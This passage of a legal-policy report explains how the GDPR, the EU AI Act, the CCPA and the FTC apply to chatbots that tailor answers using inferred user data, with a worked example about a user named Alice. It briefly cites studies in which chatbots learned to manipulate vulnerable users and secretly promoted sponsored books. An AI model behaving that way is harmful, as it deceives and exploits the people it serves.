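The European Commission has proposed loosening some of these rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the proposal would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could also claim that it needs an automated decision for a contract even where a human could make the same decision. The proposal would give companies more grounds to refuse access requests or charge for them, including that the requests are abusive.

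Member states have resisted parts of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise draft from the Council, which represents their governments, seemed to drop the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* confirms that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data. The Council still has to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament, so the current GDPR still applies.

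### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, by contrast, has already been amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendments are best known for postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Most general chatbots aren't classed as high-risk.

Two older prohibitions in Article 5 are more relevant to tailoring, and both have applied since February 2025. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up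 to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These prohibitions depend on what a system does to people, so they apply equally to a saved memory, a discarded score and a guess inside the network. They also cover unintended harm, so a chatbot that learned from user feedback to manipulate a vulnerable 2% of its users, as Williams and Carroll's models did in simulations, could break the law.

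But the requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The chatbots that secretly promoted sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment were deceptive and changed many people's choices, but choosing the wrong e-book does little harm. Advertising diet pills to a teenager with anorexia would be a much clearer case, because of her age and the danger to her health. Loneliness and grief aren't on the list of vulnerabilities, and it is uncertain whether they would count as a "social situation". A violation would also be hard to prove if a system manipulated only a few people and its average effect looked harmless.

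The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act do not require a chatbot to tell anyone that it tailored an answer. They require chatbots to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the main ones cover systems of any age, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026). Older generative systems had longer to start marking their output as AI-generated, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists 2 December 2026 as the end of that grace period. Operators of emotion-recognition systems must inform people, but the Act defines these as systems that use biometric data such as a voice or a face, so the duty does not cover a chatbot that detects distress from the content of typed messages.

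The amendments also added prohibitions on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Two less publicised changes are more relevant to tailoring. Operators of any AI system may now, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, use special-category data to detect and correct bias. This could help a company check whether its chatbot treats Black and white users differently, which is hard to do without data on their race. The European AI Office has gained wider powers over chatbots whose maker also makes the underlying model, or belongs to the same group of companies. When a national authority asks it to act on such a system, the office has four months to say whether it will.

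### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California's privacy law, the CCPA, is more explicit than the GDPR about inferences. As Loomba and Leong explain, it treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to profile a consumer, and it gives consumers the right to correct them. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who ask what a company knows about them are entitled to the inferences it has generated itself, although the company may withhold trade secrets about its method.

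The CCPA's definition of personal information covers inferences drawn to create a profile of a consumer. A saved conclusion about a user's health clearly qualifies, but a score that shapes a single answer and is then discarded may not. Since 2025 the CCPA has also recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. That might extend to what a network has learned about a named person during training, but whether it applies to a temporary guess about a user is untested.

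California also has new rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology was used, and in many cases let people opt out. But the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and they exclude advertising. They could therefore apply to a chatbot that screens job applicants, but almost certainly not to one that gives a user cautious careers advice.

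The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

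Nothing public shows that the FTC is investigating how chatbots profile people. It could still investigate whether a company has broken its own promises, such as those in its privacy policy, because breaking them may deceive consumers. For example, the agency could check OpenAI's promise that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers against internal documents that outside researchers never see. Such an investigation would not give individual users a right to see their profiles.

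### One request, worked through

Suppose that Alice lives in Dublin and uses a chatbot with a memory and access to her email. In March she asked for a 10-kilometre training plan and got four runs a week. In November the same request produces two gentle runs and a suggestion to see a doctor. She writes to the operator to ask what the chatbot has inferred about her health and why its advice changed. On the current law, the reply should look roughly like this:

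| What the operator has | What Alice should get |
|---|---|
| Her chats and the saved note "User had a fever in October" | A copy |
| A saved conclusion: "May have a recurring illness, confidence 0.7" | A copy, including the confidence score |
| Records of where the conclusion came from, its purpose and who received it | This information, and how long the operator will keep the conclusion |
| An email in which her brother describes his own diagnosis | Probably a version that protects her brother's privacy |
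| A distress score that the system deleted in October | Nothing, because no data remains |
| The method for choosing between plans | An explanation only if Article 22 applies |
| A guess held only in the network's activations | No rule clearly settles this |

The saved conclusion is the most important item, and the operator can't withhold it just because its own software produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court held that the customer could use her right of access to get the credit profile the company had generated about her. The operator also can't reject the whole request just because one email concerns the user's brother. The GDPR protects other people's rights, but it states that protecting them shouldn't lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

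Alice would find it harder to compel an answer to her second question. A gentler running plan is unlikely to count as a significant effect, so the operator probably has no specific duty to explain the logic behind it. She would learn that the system inferred she may be ill, but would have to work out for herself that this changed the plan. The GDPR's general requirement of fairness and transparency supports a fuller answer, but doesn't specify how much the operator must explain.

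If the same chatbot belonged to an insurer and automatically excluded her from a health programme, Article 22 would probably apply. The operator could then run her request 100 times with the saved conclusion and 100 times without it, and might tell her that the system excluded her in 90 of the runs with it and 5 of the runs without it. This would show her which information mattered and what to dispute, without revealing the model's weights. She could ask for a human to review the decision. If she believed the comparison was misleading, and the operator said that further details were trade secrets, a regulator or court would have to examine those details.

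If the operator had kept a safety summary suggesting that Alice might harm herself, the right of access would seem to include it, even though the product never displays it. The operator might fear that she would use the summary to get round its safeguards. The GDPR lets companies limit access to protect the rights of others, which could justify withholding parts of a summary about a threat to another person. It is much less clear that a company may withhold a summary to protect the user from herself, unless national law provides for it.

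To look for the guess in the network's activations, the operator could run the saved chats through the model again and read the activations with a linear probe. But the right of access covers data that an operator is processing, and it does not plainly require a new analysis. The analysis would also create a new estimate of Alice's health, which might be wrong and would itself count as health data.
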